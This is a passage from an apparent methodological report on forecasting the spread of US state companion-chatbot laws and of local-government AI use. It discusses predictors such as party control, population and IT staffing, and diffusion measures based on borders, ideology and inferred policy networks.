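The coefficient on earlier bills has the same weakness. It was estimated when the average state had introduced fewer than four bills over five years, and it implies that each bill doubles the odds of adoption. Pham and colleagues counted 119 bills in Massachusetts. Doubling the odds 119 times makes adoption almost certain, yet the state still has no companion chatbot law.

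Economic size would have predicted which states adopted chatbot laws well in 2025, when the adopters were California and New York, but badly in 2026. Idaho, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Hawaii, each with less than 1 per cent of the national economy, signed laws that year, while Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania did not. Using adoption by bordering states as a predictor would also have missed most of the copying. Of the four states whose bills NPR traced largely to California's SB 243, only Oregon borders California.

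Party control has held up better as a predictor, at least in direction. At the start of 2026 Democrats held 16 trifectas and Republicans 23. After removing earlier adopters and states without a regular session, 14 Democratic, 20 Republican and 10 divided states were at risk of adopting. Six of the Democratic states and four of the Republican ones adopted a companion chatbot law, so the odds of adoption under Democratic control were about five times those elsewhere. The study's coefficients imply a ratio of six to nine. On Brennen's wider count, which has eight Republican adopters, the ratio is only about two. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early American AI policymaking appeared bipartisan, and the wider count looks similar.

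Simply refitting the same model to the new laws would give misleading estimates for states with divided government. None of the ten adopted in 2026, which would happen by chance about one time in thirteen at the average hazard of 23 per cent. Yet a logit model with a term for divided government would push its coefficient towards minus infinity and give Michigan, the nearest candidate for a thirteenth law, no chance of adopting. Carter and Signorino mention penalised estimation as a remedy for this problem, known as separation. It keeps such coefficients finite by pulling extreme values towards zero.

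A better remedy is to add data on adoptions of other policies. Mallinson and Jansa endorse partial pooling, which fits one model to many policies at once. Each policy has its own baseline, so popular and obscure laws can spread at different speeds, but all policies share the coefficients on predictors such as party control. The forecaster then needs the twelve chatbot laws only to estimate their baseline, and can use hundreds of older adoptions to estimate how states differ. This assumes that the predictors affect the adoption of chatbot laws about as they affected the adoption of the average older policy. A forecaster can relax that assumption by letting one or two coefficients, such as the one on party control, vary between policies.

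## Choosing the predictors: what separates leaders from laggards

A pooled model takes its coefficients from hundreds of older policies, but the forecaster still has to decide which state characteristics to include. Some evidence supports each of population, income, education, legislative staff, party control, public demand, the local technology industry and the form of government. Including them all would repeat the mistake of Parinandi and colleagues, who fitted fifteen predictors to 27 laws. The forecaster also needs to know each predictor's value before the forecast year begins, which rules out many measures that explain past adoptions well.

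### Size, wealth and staff

Boehmke and Skinner tested several of these characteristics against the share of available policies that each state adopted in each two-year period from the 1960s to the 1990s. More populous, richer and more urban states adopted more policies. The usual explanation is that large, rich states have spare resources to research new programmes and absorb the losses if they fail. Population had a modest effect. Each extra million residents added about 0.13 percentage points to an adoption rate that averaged just under 5 per cent, so a state with ten million more people than another would adopt about a quarter faster.

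DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that a state's resources predict whether it introduces new policies. The two results are compatible because rich states may adopt existing policies faster without inventing more of them. For companion chatbot laws, the rate of adoption is the relevant outcome because New York and California have already passed the first ones.

Professional legislatures, which have long sessions and large staffs, did not adopt more policies in Boehmke and Skinner's data. The coefficient was negative at first and disappeared once they controlled for changes over time. The invented example in the previous section gave a full-time legislature a coefficient of 0.8, but this evidence supports a figure much closer to zero. Volden and Shipan found that antismoking laws spread from cities to the state more readily in some states than in others, depending on how professional the legislature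 was and how strong the health advocates were. Professional staff may therefore help lawmakers pick up ideas from elsewhere without making them more active in general.

The twenty-four states that let voters propose laws by ballot initiative did not consistently adopt more either.

### Party control

Party control has become a much stronger predictor of adoption. Boehmke and Skinner found that states with more liberal governments adopted more in all six of their models, but their data stop in the 1990s. Across the 602 policies DellaVigna and Kim studied, the best predictor of adoption before 2000 was whether nearby states had already adopted the policy. Since 2000, it has been whether states controlled by the same party have adopted it. DellaVigna and Kim also cite a 2021 study by Mallinson that found growing polarisation.

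Voters' opinions explain only part of this change. When DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' policy views and for migration between states, the coefficient on similar voting fell by nearly a third, but the coefficient on similar party control hardly changed.

Medicaid shows how far party can outweigh need. States began joining in 1966, and when each one joined was unrelated to how it voted. When the Affordable Care Act offered to expand the programme almost entirely at federal expense, a state's Republican vote share predicted very accurately when it would accept, even though Republican states had more residents who stood to gain.

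Laws on the same subject can differ in how partisan they are. DellaVigna and Kim found that state laws on Covid-19 split along party lines, while other vaccination laws since 1980 had not. A forecaster should therefore let the party coefficient for chatbot laws differ from the average, and re-estimate it as more states adopt them.

### What separated early cities from late ones

City data allow a finer comparison because they cover more governments. The table converts the coefficients from Shipan and Volden's study of 675 cities into changes in the odds that a city adopts an antismoking law in a given year. Each range covers four models, one for each mechanism of diffusion.

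| Difference between two cities | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| 100,000 more residents | +3 to +5% |
| Ten points more adults with a high school diploma | +29 to +54% |
| $1,000 more income per resident | −2 to +4% |
| One point more workers in health services | +3 to +5% |
| Mayor and council instead of another form of government | −11 to −29% |
| One point more smokers in the state | −4 to −8% |

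A city of a million people had odds of adoption 29 to 50 per cent higher than a city of 100,000, about the same increase as for a city where the share of high school graduates was ten percentage points higher. Education was a more reliable predictor than income. The income coefficient turned slightly negative in the model that accounted for how many people in the state already lived under similar laws, so part of the apparent effect of wealth probably came from being in a state where other cities had acted.

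The rows on health workers and smokers measure public demand and opposition. Forecasters have no equally good measures for chatbots. The nearest equivalents are lawsuits by local families and the activity of child safety groups, and nobody has tested whether these predict adoption.

Cities run by an appointed manager or a commission tended to act sooner than those with a mayor and council. But the difference was not significant in one of the four models, and Shipan and Volden cite evidence that the forms of city government have grown more alike. The form of government therefore deserves little weight as a predictor.

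Surprisingly, cities tended to adopt more antismoking laws in states where tobacco lobbyists made up a larger share of all lobbyists. Shipan and Volden suspect that antismoking campaigners who expected to lose in the state capital turned to city councils. If campaigners for AI rules do the same, a state's failure to pass a bill could make its cities more likely to adopt their own rules.

### Why rich states introduce more AI bills and pass a smaller share

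*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution, examines which states introduce AI bills, a question easily confused with which bills pass. The study covers 385 bills from all fifty states and uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome.

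States tended to produce many bills if they had either a young population and Democratic-leaning voters, or a high income and a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. Few bills came from states with Republican-leaning voters, or from states with older populations that were also poor or had a Republican governor. The method gives no coefficients or margins of error, so a forecaster cannot turn these combinations directly into hazard rates.

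Wealth and education seem to have the opposite effect on whether bills pass. Kim's 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, used logistic regression on more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 to predict which ones passed. Bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies and more educated populations. They were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors, and in states with more technology jobs and greater institutional capacity. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) also found higher failure rates in richer and more educated states, and lower failure rates where the business environment was strong.

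The conflict disappears once the unit is clear. In the first analysis the unit is the state, and in Kim's regression it is the bill. A state adopts a rule if at least one bill passes, so its chance depends on the number of bills, n, as well as on each bill's chance, p:

chance of at least one law = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a rich state introduces ten chatbot bills, each with an 8 per cent chance of passing, and a poorer state introduces two, each with a 20 per cent chance. The rich state is more likely to pass at least one, at 57 per cent against 36, despite its lower pass rate. This calculation treats the bills as independent, which exaggerates the gap, because ten bills on one subject usually compete for a single slot and tend to fail together.

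Rich states probably also pass a smaller share of their bills because of the subjects those bills cover. In the second Brookings analysis, 38.6 per cent of bills on responsible governance passed, compared with 15.5 per cent of those on transparency. Bills to protect individuals had the lowest pass rate. According to the first analysis, these bills were most common in rich Democratic-leaning states with high poverty, such as California and New York.

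The second analysis used a snapshot from 20 October 2025, when 80 per cent of the transparency bills were still pending. It looked for conditions associated with bills not passing, and grouped pending bills with failed ones. Many of the pending bills could still pass in 2026, so the data are again right-censored. States with few highly skilled workers were less likely to pass their bills and also less likely to reject them, which suggests that their bills stayed pending.

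The companion chatbot laws can be used to test whether introducing bills leads to adoption. Denford and colleagues name ten states with a combination of characteristics associated with many bills. Seven of them were at risk of adopting in 2026, and two did, Washington and Connecticut (29 per cent). Of the other 37 states at risk, eight adopted (22 per cent). With so few states, that difference could easily be chance. Denford and colleagues also singled out Rhode Island and Hawaii, among other states, for introducing few transparency bills, a category that includes chatbot bills, yet both signed a companion chatbot law within months. A high count of AI bills is therefore a weak reason to expect an early law on any one subject.

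Kim's findings on sponsors are more useful. Bills did much better when the sponsor belonged to the party that held both the legislature and the governorship. No sponsor can meet that condition in a state with divided government, which fits the fact that none of the ten divided states at risk in 2026 adopted. Forecasters know the sponsor's party only after a bill is introduced, so it helps with forecasts made during a session but not with those made a year ahead.

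A bill's subject also affects which party is interested. Kim found that Democratic sponsors concentrated on oversight and risk, and Republican sponsors on school curricula, safety and the regulation of content. A law that protects children from harmful chatbots could appeal to both parties, which may be why Republican states such as Idaho and Georgia have passed one.

### Self-driving cars as an earlier AI rule

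Self-driving cars were the first AI application that most states legislated on. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues sorted the laws that states passed from 2010 to 2023 into six components: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing, requirements for operators, testing, and data privacy. California had all six, Florida, Michigan and Nevada had five each, and ten states had none.

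The states that led on self-driving cars did not also lead on chatbots, which is evidence against a general readiness to regulate AI. The twelve states with a companion chatbot law average 1.9 of the six components, and the other 38 average 2.2. Four of the ten states with no component (Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska and Rhode Island) have a chatbot law, while Florida, Michigan and Nevada, all leaders on self-driving cars, do not.

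The likely reason is that many of the car laws helped the industry. Alabama exempted trucks driving in close formation from a rule on following distance, and Florida let people in charge of a self-driving car use their phones. A state can be keen to attract car testing and reluctant to restrict chatbots, or the reverse. The comparison is rough because the classification treats a task force on testing and a full testing programme as the same component, but it supports Gray's view that a state's record helps only when the laws are closely related.

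It also complicates the use of the local technology industry as a predictor. Kim found that technology jobs are associated with bill passage, while Denford and colleagues, in their second analysis, suggest that technology firms may slow bills in rich Democratic-leaning states. Both may be right if firms support some AI bills and oppose others. In that case, the direction of the effect depends on the bill, and this predictor is unsuitable for a model that pools many kinds of law.

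### What predicts AI use in local government

The closest precedent for AI use is earlier government technology, where the evidence points mostly to size. Shipan and Volden cite Moon's 2002 study of municipal websites, in which larger cities and cities run by an appointed manager were more likely to have one. *Why do cities go smart?* (2025) used a 2016 survey by ICMA, the city managers' association, to study sensors and other "smart city" technology in the United States. Larger local governments were more engaged with the technology, as were those that worked with other public bodies, companies and peers on funding and purchasing. The survey was taken only once, so the partnerships may have come after the technology.

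*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption in Canadian Local Governments* (Wan, 2023) compares AI with the computer systems that local governments began buying in the 1970s. Both were expected to improve efficiency and required money and skilled staff, though AI systems were harder to explain and more prone to bias. This supports using the older technology as a guide to AI adoption, at least for systems that an authority has to build or buy.

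The most detailed statistical study of AI use comes from Germany. Clim, Man and Oncioiu (2025), in *Mapping Territorial Disparities in Artificial Intelligence Adoption Across Local Public Administrations*, used data for 2022 on 347 local administrations. They counted an administration as an adopter if it had at least one AI system, such as a chatbot for residents or software that sorts requests, and 36 per cent qualified. Their regression estimated how much each characteristic changed the probability of adoption:

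| Difference between two administrations | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| One point more IT specialists among staff | +5.6 points |
| A university in the area | +2.7 points |
| One point more staff with a degree | +2.1 points |
| Larger population | No clear effect |

Administrations in higher-income and more urban areas were also more likely to adopt AI. IT staff made up 3.1 per cent of the average administration's workforce, so an administration with 5 per cent would be about eleven percentage points more likely than average to have an AI system.

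In Japan, the prefectures and largest cities adopted generative AI well ahead of the smaller municipalities. This is compatible with the German result for population, because the Japanese figures compare groups by size alone, while the German model controls for the share of IT staff, income and degree of urbanisation. Size probably matters mainly because large authorities employ more specialists. Forecasters can therefore use population as a substitute for staffing data, and leave it out if they have that data.

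About 10 per cent of the variation in the tendency to adopt lay between the sixteen German states. In this type of model, that is enough for an administration with a 36 per cent chance of adopting in an average state to have a chance of about 49 per cent in a state one standard deviation above average and 24 per cent in a state one standard deviation below. Clim and colleagues also give probabilities of 72 per cent for an innovative western administration and 19.5 per cent for a remote rural one, but these come from simulated profiles and are not observed adoption rates.

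The sample limits how well these results generalize. Clim and colleagues selected administrations partly because they reported on digital projects, which probably raised the adoption rate, and filled in missing data with estimates. The data also come from the year ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot subscription needs much less technical support than a system for sorting requests, so IT staff may have less effect on the adoption of generative tools.

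Work on Sweden points to leadership instead. *From Readiness to Public Value*, by Kadarla, Jonathan and Perjons, surveyed officials in 30 of Sweden's 290 municipalities in early 2025. In a regression with three predictors, support from municipal leaders was significant (p = 0.043), but budget (p = 0.422) and public trust (p = 0.477) were not. With 30 responses, the regression could detect only a large effect, so it is not evidence that budget is unimportant. The same officials rated both their leaders and their municipality's progress, and those whose AI projects were going well may have rated their leaders more generously.

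Wan's study of Edmonton, a leader among Canadian cities, also lists support from senior managers among nine factors, along with AI-specific resources and a culture of risk-taking. Because Edmonton was chosen for its success, the study cannot show whether slower cities lacked these things. Leadership support is also hard to observe in advance, so the forecaster needs a dated public sign of it, such as a council's vote for an AI strategy or the appointment of an official to run AI projects.

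### Why early and late adopters differ

A predictor that identifies the leaders may not predict later adopters well, partly because the leaders leave the risk set once they adopt. State size predicted the chatbot laws of New York and California well, but it was little help in predicting the ten states that followed.

A predictor can weaken over time even if no state's own hazard changes. In an invented example, half of ten large states and half of ten small ones are keen on a law for reasons the model cannot measure. The yearly hazard is 60 per cent for keen large states and 10 per cent for reluctant ones, compared with 20 and 3.3 per cent for small states. In the first year, the average large state is therefore three times as likely to adopt as the average small one. By the second year, most of the keen large states have adopted, so the large states that remain are mostly reluctant, and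 the ratio falls to about 2.3.

Adoption also gets easier. The first state to regulate companion chatbots has to define them and work out what their makers must do, which takes expert staff. Later states can start from an existing text, so spare resources should matter less to them. Politics can become more important at the same time, which fits Mallinson and Jansa's account of a policy's later stages.

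A pooled model can allow for this with separate coefficients for the early and late adopters of each policy. If the ceiling for chatbot laws is 30, the twelve adopters are already 40 per cent of the total, well into what Rogers called the early majority. For 2027, the forecaster should therefore use coefficients from the middle of past policies' spread, where population matters less than it did among the first few states.

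### A short list for AI rules

Four predictors are enough to forecast companion chatbot laws: party control, population, the state's record on closely related laws, and whether a chamber has already passed a bill. The legislative calendar determines which states belong in the risk set, so it is not included as a predictor.

General innovativeness scores are a reasonable starting measure of a state's record of adopting policies. *SPID* (Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues) provides such scores for its policy database, including scores that change over time and can be compared across topics. The forecaster should add the state's record on children's online safety and data privacy laws, which are more closely related to chatbot laws. Income, urbanisation and education can stay out because they overlap heavily with population and party, and twelve chatbot laws are too few to separate their effects.

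A bill that has passed one chamber is the most direct sign of what a legislature may do, but it may expire when a two-year session ends. Virginia's SB 796 is still alive in 2027, though Michigan's SB 760 may not be. If SB 760 dies, the Senate's vote for it would still be evidence of support for a new bill.

Any forecast for 2027 needs updated data on party control. Thirty-six states elected governors in November 2026 and most elected legislators, so the trifecta counts from the start of 2026 will be out of date in January. The table shows what the 2026 record implies for each type of control. The adjusted hazards are calculated by adding five imaginary states to each group, all with the average hazard, which pulls extreme results towards the average and is a simple form of partial pooling.

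| Control in 2026 | At risk in 2026 | Adopted | Adjusted hazard | Adjusted hazard, wider count | At risk in 2027 if control is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic trifecta | 14 | 6 | 38% | 40% | 8 |
| Republican trifecta | 20 | 4 | 21% | 38% | 19 |
| Divided | 10 | 0 | 8% | 11% | 11 |

Brennen's wider count has eight Republican adopters instead of four. Under the narrower definition, the hazards predict between seven and eight adoptions in 2027 if party control doesn't change in any state. That is slightly fewer than the eight or nine predicted by a constant hazard, because half of the remaining states are Republican trifectas.

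Each state that moved from divided to Democratic control would add about 0.3 expected adoptions, so five such states would add one or two laws. A move from Republican to Democratic control would add 0.17 under the narrower definition and almost nothing under the wider one.

These adjustments are probably too large. DellaVigna and Kim compared states before and after a switch from divided to unified government. Since 2000, a switch has made states more likely to pass laws that match the governing party's position but has had no effect on bipartisan laws. The chatbot laws, two-thirds of them from Democratic states, fall between the two types. Halving the adjustments is a reasonable starting point, which can be checked against the results of the 2027 sessions.

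A change of governor can affect adoption more than a state's trifecta status suggests. Governor Hobbs vetoed HB 2311, so Arizona's adoption hazard for 2027 depends mainly on who is governor then and whether the bill's sponsors address her objections.

### A short list for AI use

The predictors for AI use are mostly administrative. The best-supported one is the share of IT specialists on the staff, and population can substitute for it where no staffing data exist. A term for the region or state captures shared infrastructure and support, such as a joint purchasing contract. A sign of leadership with a known date, such as an AI strategy, is worth testing, though the evidence for it comes from small surveys.

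Party control is not on this list because neither the German nor the Swedish model included it. It could matter for contested uses such as police facial recognition, but parties have less to disagree about with a tool that drafts letters.

For Japan's smaller municipalities, a forecaster can also use whether a municipality is already running a trial of generative AI. The ministry's survey separates these municipalities from those that have no plans. A trial, like a bill that has passed one chamber, is a formal step towards adoption. With three rounds of the survey, the forecaster can calculate what share of the municipalities with a trial in one round had adopted a tool by the next, and use that rate in place of the 24 to 26 per cent average.

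## Adding the influence of other jurisdictions

The short list of predictors for chatbot laws describes each state on its own, so Michigan's predicted hazard for 2027 is the same no matter which other states have adopted. To include a peer effect (the change in a jurisdiction's hazard caused by adoption among its neighbours or politically similar governments), the forecaster needs a number for each state and year that measures adoption among the governments that influence it. Researchers mostly base that number on borders, ideology, or a network inferred from many past adoptions.

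### Borders, ideology and party

Suppose five states, A to E, lie in a row, so that each borders only the next. A and E have adopted a law. Each state has an ideology score from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), with A at 80 and E at 75. Past policies suggest that B tends to follow both A and E, and that D tends to follow E. The three measures are:

border share = bordering states that have adopted / all bordering states

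closeness = 1 − |own score − average score of adopters| / 100

sources = number of adopters among the states that this state tends to follow

| State | Ideology score | Border share | Closeness | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 35 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 0.925 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |

C is the most likely next adopter by ideology but the least likely by the other two measures, so the choice of measure can reverse a forecast.

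Borders have only weakly predicted which states adopt chatbot laws. Seven of the 44 states at risk in 2026 bordered New York or California. Two of the seven, Connecticut and Oregon, adopted laws (29 per cent), as did eight of the other 37 (22 per cent). This small gap is consistent with Parinandi and colleagues' finding of an unclear neighbour effect for AI laws. For 2027, the border share is 0.6 for Massachusetts and Nevada but zero for Michigan and Virginia, although one chamber in each of the latter two states has already passed a bill.

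In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Volden, Butler and colleagues found experimental evidence that ideology affects whom officials learn from. They gave US municipal officials descriptions of other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology predisposed them against a policy were less willing to learn more about it. But ideology can matter less as a policy matures. Mallinson and Jansa report that medical marijuana laws first seemed to spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when researchers added later adoptions.

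DellaVigna and Kim use a measure that also allows for chance. For each state, they take the closest third of the other states, by distance for example, and count the adopters among them. The score is the probability that random adoption would have put fewer adopters in that group, minus the probability that it would have put more. If 16 of the other 47 states have adopted, chance alone would put about five in the closest third. Five adopters there give a score of 0.01, and ten give 0.998. In the five-state example, C's two closest states by ideology are A and E, which have both adopted. Two adopters can fall among four other states in six ways, five of which put fewer than two in C's pair, so C scores 5/6, or 0.83. By borders, C scores −0.83.

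Every score runs from −1 to 1, so the coefficients are comparable. For the 2010s they were 0.64 for states under the same party's full control, 0.48 for similar voting, 0.42 for distance and 0.20 for similar demographics and economies. Raising the party score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption by 1.9, compared with 1.5 for distance. Adoption by other divided states did not help predict adoption in a divided state, so the party score does not help forecast adoption in Michigan, which is divided.

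DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of a hypothetical policy that starts in California. The policy spread mainly through the West with the coefficients for the 1990s, while with those for the 2010s it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast. Of the ten states that adopted chatbot laws in 2026, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Rhode Island fit the later pattern, but Idaho, Nebraska, Georgia and Iowa do not.

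### Inferring a network from past adoptions

Some states regularly follow others that are neither nearby nor obviously similar. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014) inferred such links from adoption dates alone in *Persistent Policy Pathways*, a conference paper that a journal published in revised form in 2015. They used the years in which states adopted 187 policies to infer, for each year, which states were sources and which states followed them.

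Their algorithm, NetInf, looks for links that explain many adoptions at once. A link from A to B can explain B's adoption of a policy only if A adopted it earlier, and a short delay counts for more than a long one. The weight for a delay of d years is λe^(−λd), and they set λ at 0.5, which makes the average delay two years. Here is a simplified calculation for three invented policies.

| Policy | A adopts | B adopts | C adopts |
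|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 2011 | 2013 |
| 2 | 2014 | 2016 | 2015 |
| 3 | 2018 | 2019 | Never |

A one-year delay has a weight of 0.30 and a two-year delay 0.18. Suppose an adoption that no link explains has a weight of 0.01. Each adoption that a new link explains better adds the logarithm of the ratio of its new weight to its old one, and the link's gain is the sum of these logarithms. The link from A to B explains all three of B's adoptions, for a gain of 3.4 + 2.9 + 3.4 = 9.7. The link from C to B explains only the second, for a gain of 3.4. NetInf therefore adds the link from A first. It then recalculates the gain from the link from C, which falls to 0.5 because that link only shortens the delay from two years to one for an adoption that A already explains.

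The algorithm adds links in this way until it reaches a preset number. Desmarais and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings and chose the one that best predicted adoptions, which used 300 of the 2,450 possible links and inferred them from the previous 35 years. Each year's network uses only earlier adoptions, as a forecast requires. But the researchers chose the settings that fit the whole period best, so a strict backtest would have to choose them again using only earlier data.

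New York sent the most links from 1960 to 1984, Florida from 1985 to 1994 and California from 1995 to 2009. In the last five years of that period, Connecticut, New Jersey, Florida and Washington ranked next after California. New York was not among the top fifteen in the 2000s, so its early chatbot law may influence other states less than California's.

Florida's influence stands out because innovativeness rankings put the state only twelfth or thirteenth. Florida was the first adopter of 13 policies, compared with 24 for California and 18 for New York. But New York never adopted seven of those 13 and California never adopted five, so Florida's influence explains later adoptions that theirs cannot. If Florida passes a chatbot law, it may influence states that pay little attention to California.

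Only 10 to 20 per cent of the links joined neighbouring states. As a check, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers since 1981 for the phrase "modeled after" followed by a state's name. States named in more of these stories also sent more links. The correlation was 0.70, or 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of New York and California.

The network helps prediction less than this might suggest. In a model of 151 policies, replacing the count of adopting neighbours with the count of adopting sources made the fit worse. Using both counts gave the best fit, but each adopting neighbour raised the odds of adoption by about 21 per cent, and each adopting source by only 7 per cent. Sources did better than neighbours for lotteries and capital punishment. For a new subject such as chatbots, the best approach is probably to include both counts and estimate their weights from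 the pooled data.

A single network for all policies may also fit AI rules poorly, although Desmarais and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of policy followed different networks. *A Network Comparison of the Diffusion of State Electoral Laws* (2025) infers separate networks from 19 election policies and compares them with the general one. Twelve chatbot laws are far too few to infer a network from, but a forecaster could try using children's online safety and data privacy laws.

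### Networks inside the hazard model, and models of pairs

NetInf uses no information about the states except their adoption dates. When Desmarais and colleagues simulated adoptions that depended only on state characteristics, with no copying, the algorithm still inferred links between similar states.

A larger team that included all three of them later developed network event history analysis to deal with this. It puts the links into the hazard equation beside the ordinary predictors:

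log odds of adoption = baseline + effects of the state's own characteristics + effects of the sources that have adopted

A source government's effect is largest just after it adopts a policy and then fades. A link now has to help explain adoptions beyond what party control, population and the other predictors explain. The software page of desmarais-lab (2025) includes an example with 20 simulated governments, 50 policies and 25 true links. Without any links, a government's hazard of adopting a policy is about 5 per cent a year, and a link to a government that has just adopted it raises this to about 20 per cent.

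The program first searches for links and then estimates their effects in a logistic regression. Because it uses the same data for both steps, the estimates will look more certain than they are. The method also cannot account for similarities between states that the predictors miss. If two states both have a strong parents' lobby and the data do not measure it, the program can still report a link between them because of the lobby.

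Dyadic models use pairs of governments as the unit of analysis. In a given year, each row pairs a state that has the law with one that does not, and the outcome is 1 if the second state adopts it. The five-state example has six rows, pairing each of A and E with each of B, C and D. If C then adopts, both of its rows are scored 1, regardless of whether C followed A, E or neither.

Pairing states lets the predictors describe a relationship, such as the distance between two capitals. Bricker and LaCombe's *The Ties that Bind Us* builds one such predictor from a survey of which states citizens see as similar. But the number of rows exaggerates the evidence. The twelve states with chatbot laws and the 38 without form 456 pairs for 2027, but only 38 legislatures will be deciding whether to adopt one. A forecaster who uses pairs must allow for this overlap and then convert the results back into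 one probability for each state, so dyadic models are better for studying which states follow which than for forecasting.

### Copying, resemblance and shared events

All these measures record which states adopted and when, but states can adopt close together for different reasons. They may copy each other, reach the same decision separately because they are similar, or be affected by the same event. Braun and Gilardi (2006) note that diffusion researchers have long accepted this. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared a model in which governments learn from one another with one in which they learn only from their own experience. The two produced such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

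*Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam, 2016) tested this on a grid of 49 simulated states choosing between a better and a worse policy. In one version, states learned only from their own results, and in the other, mainly from their neighbours'. When states saw results without error, a regression correctly showed a neighbour effect only in the second version. When they saw results with some error, it showed a significant effect in both (2.2 for the independent states and 2.8 for those learning mainly from neighbours). The regression had no term for time, and adoption was rising everywhere, so some of the false effect probably came from the shared trend. Separate yearly baselines would remove that part.

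The simulation also suggested that a better sign of influence is a government reversing its own decision without a change in its politics. With imperfect information, states that learned from neighbours often switched back and forth, but independent states did so in only four of 4,900 cases. Brennen reports that Colorado, where Democrats remained in control, in 2026 cut back its 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. This was such a reversal, but lobbying or federal pressure could explain it as well as lessons from other states could.

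### Evidence that would separate them for chatbot laws

Lawsuits over alleged harms to children had drawn wide attention by the time Republican and Democratic states passed chatbot laws in 2026. The three explanations lead to different predictions about which states act and when.

| | Copying | Resemblance | Shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| When bills appear | After a state they follow acts | When local conditions call for them | Everywhere within months of the event |
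| Who adopts | Followers of California or New York | States similar to those two | States where the harms drew most attention |
| Hazard in 2027 | Rises as adopters accumulate | Falls slowly as the keenest states adopt | Falls unless something new happens |

Republican states can't have started by following other Republican states, because none had such a law before Idaho and Nebraska adopted theirs in spring 2026. Those two either learned from Democratic states or responded to something else, such as a shared event. A shared event also fits the laws on mental health chatbots that Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed in 2025, before states began adopting chatbot laws in large numbers.

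A comparison with Colorado's 2024 act suggests the same conclusion. Other legislatures had two years to copy it, but Brennen describes a near total collapse of such broad protections in 2026, so having a leader's law to copy was not enough. The comparison covers only two kinds of law, and industry opposition may explain part of the difference between them.

According to Brennen, most of the 2026 laws build on those of New York and California, but bills with Republican support are more likely to require strong age checks and parental supervision. The lawsuits probably prompted lawmakers to borrow an available draft, which each party then adapted to its own politics.

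Forecasters could test for influence better by dating each bill's first draft, since one written before California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025 cannot be a response to the signing. They could also count the lawsuits and local news stories in each state before its 2026 session and see whether these predict adoption better than links to California do. News coverage could also be the outcome they study. *Policy Diffusion*, which analyses 52,000 newspaper paragraphs on antismoking laws, examines whether adoption by the states that a state tends to follow predicts how its newspapers frame the issue. If Ohio papers began to describe chatbots in California's terms without any case in Ohio, that would be evidence of influence.

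### What a wrong explanation does to a forecast

A peer measure can predict adoption well even if it misrepresents the cause. At the end of 2025 the only adopters were two Democratic states, which gave every other Democratic state a party score of 0.91 and every Republican state a score of −0.70. With DellaVigna and Kim's coefficient of 0.64, the odds of adoption in 2026 should have been 2.8 times as high in Democratic states. The actual ratio was 3.0. The match is partly luck, because including DellaVigna and Kim's term for similar voting would have widened the predicted gap, and on Brennen's wider count the actual ratio was only 1.1. Still, the party score did well in a year when party copying can't explain the first Republican laws, since there were no earlier Republican adopters to copy.

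Which explanation is right hardly matters for forecasting the number of states with a law at the end of 2027, if conditions stay much the same. It matters more for forecasts several years ahead and for questions about the effects of an event. If three more Republican states, including Texas, adopted early in 2027 and no others did, the party score of the remaining sixteen Republican states would rise from −0.62 to 0.13. If states influence one another, a hazard of 21 per cent in those sixteen would rise to 30 per cent, adding one or two adoptions in the following year. If the laws are separate responses to the lawsuits, there would be no extra adoptions, and a company that expected Texas to start a wave would be preparing for adoptions that would not happen.

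The explanations also imply different risks. If states copy each other, an early adoption makes others more likely, so simulated totals vary widely. If states are responding to publicity, every state's hazard can fall at once when attention moves elsewhere, or jump after a new case. A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right should run the simulation with and without the peer effect and weight the results by how likely each explanation seems. For chatbot laws, I wouldn't confidently favor either explanation, so equal weights are a reasonable start.

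### Ties between cities and agencies

Sharing a border matters less when a city decides how its staff may use AI, because residents rarely move because of such rules. City officials are more likely to hear about other cities' choices through associations such as ICMA, suppliers, or peer groups. For example, San José's city government started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that public agencies could share AI policies and purchasing documents.

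A forecaster can measure these ties with the standard definition in network research, which *Exposure Hazard and Survival Analysis of Diffusion on Social Networks* gives as the proportion of a person's contacts who have already adopted. For governments, the formula is:

exposure = sum of (strength of tie × 1 if the other government has adopted) / sum of tie strengths

Suppose a city has a tie of strength 2 to a partner in a joint purchasing contract and a tie of strength 1 to each of three fellow members of an association. If the partner and one fellow member have AI policies, the city's exposure is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Forecasters can identify ties from membership lists, conference programmes and contract records, but they need the date when each tie began.

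Coalition membership is a biased measure of influence because cities that already plan to write an AI policy are the most likely to join a coalition on AI. Members would therefore adopt sooner even if the coalition had no influence. Comparing each city's progress before and after it joined helps a little. A better comparison would use cities that joined for an unrelated reason, for example because a regional body enrolled all its members. In large coalitions, all members also have nearly the same exposure, so shared working groups or contracts would distinguish them better.

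A supplier can spread AI among its customers without the customers influencing one another. If a software company adds an AI assistant to every city's records system in the same month, the cities will seem to be copying one another, although the company made the decision. The forecaster should record the release date as a shared event and use the exposure measure only for tools that each city chooses for itself.

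## Tracing regulatory templates from one jurisdiction to another

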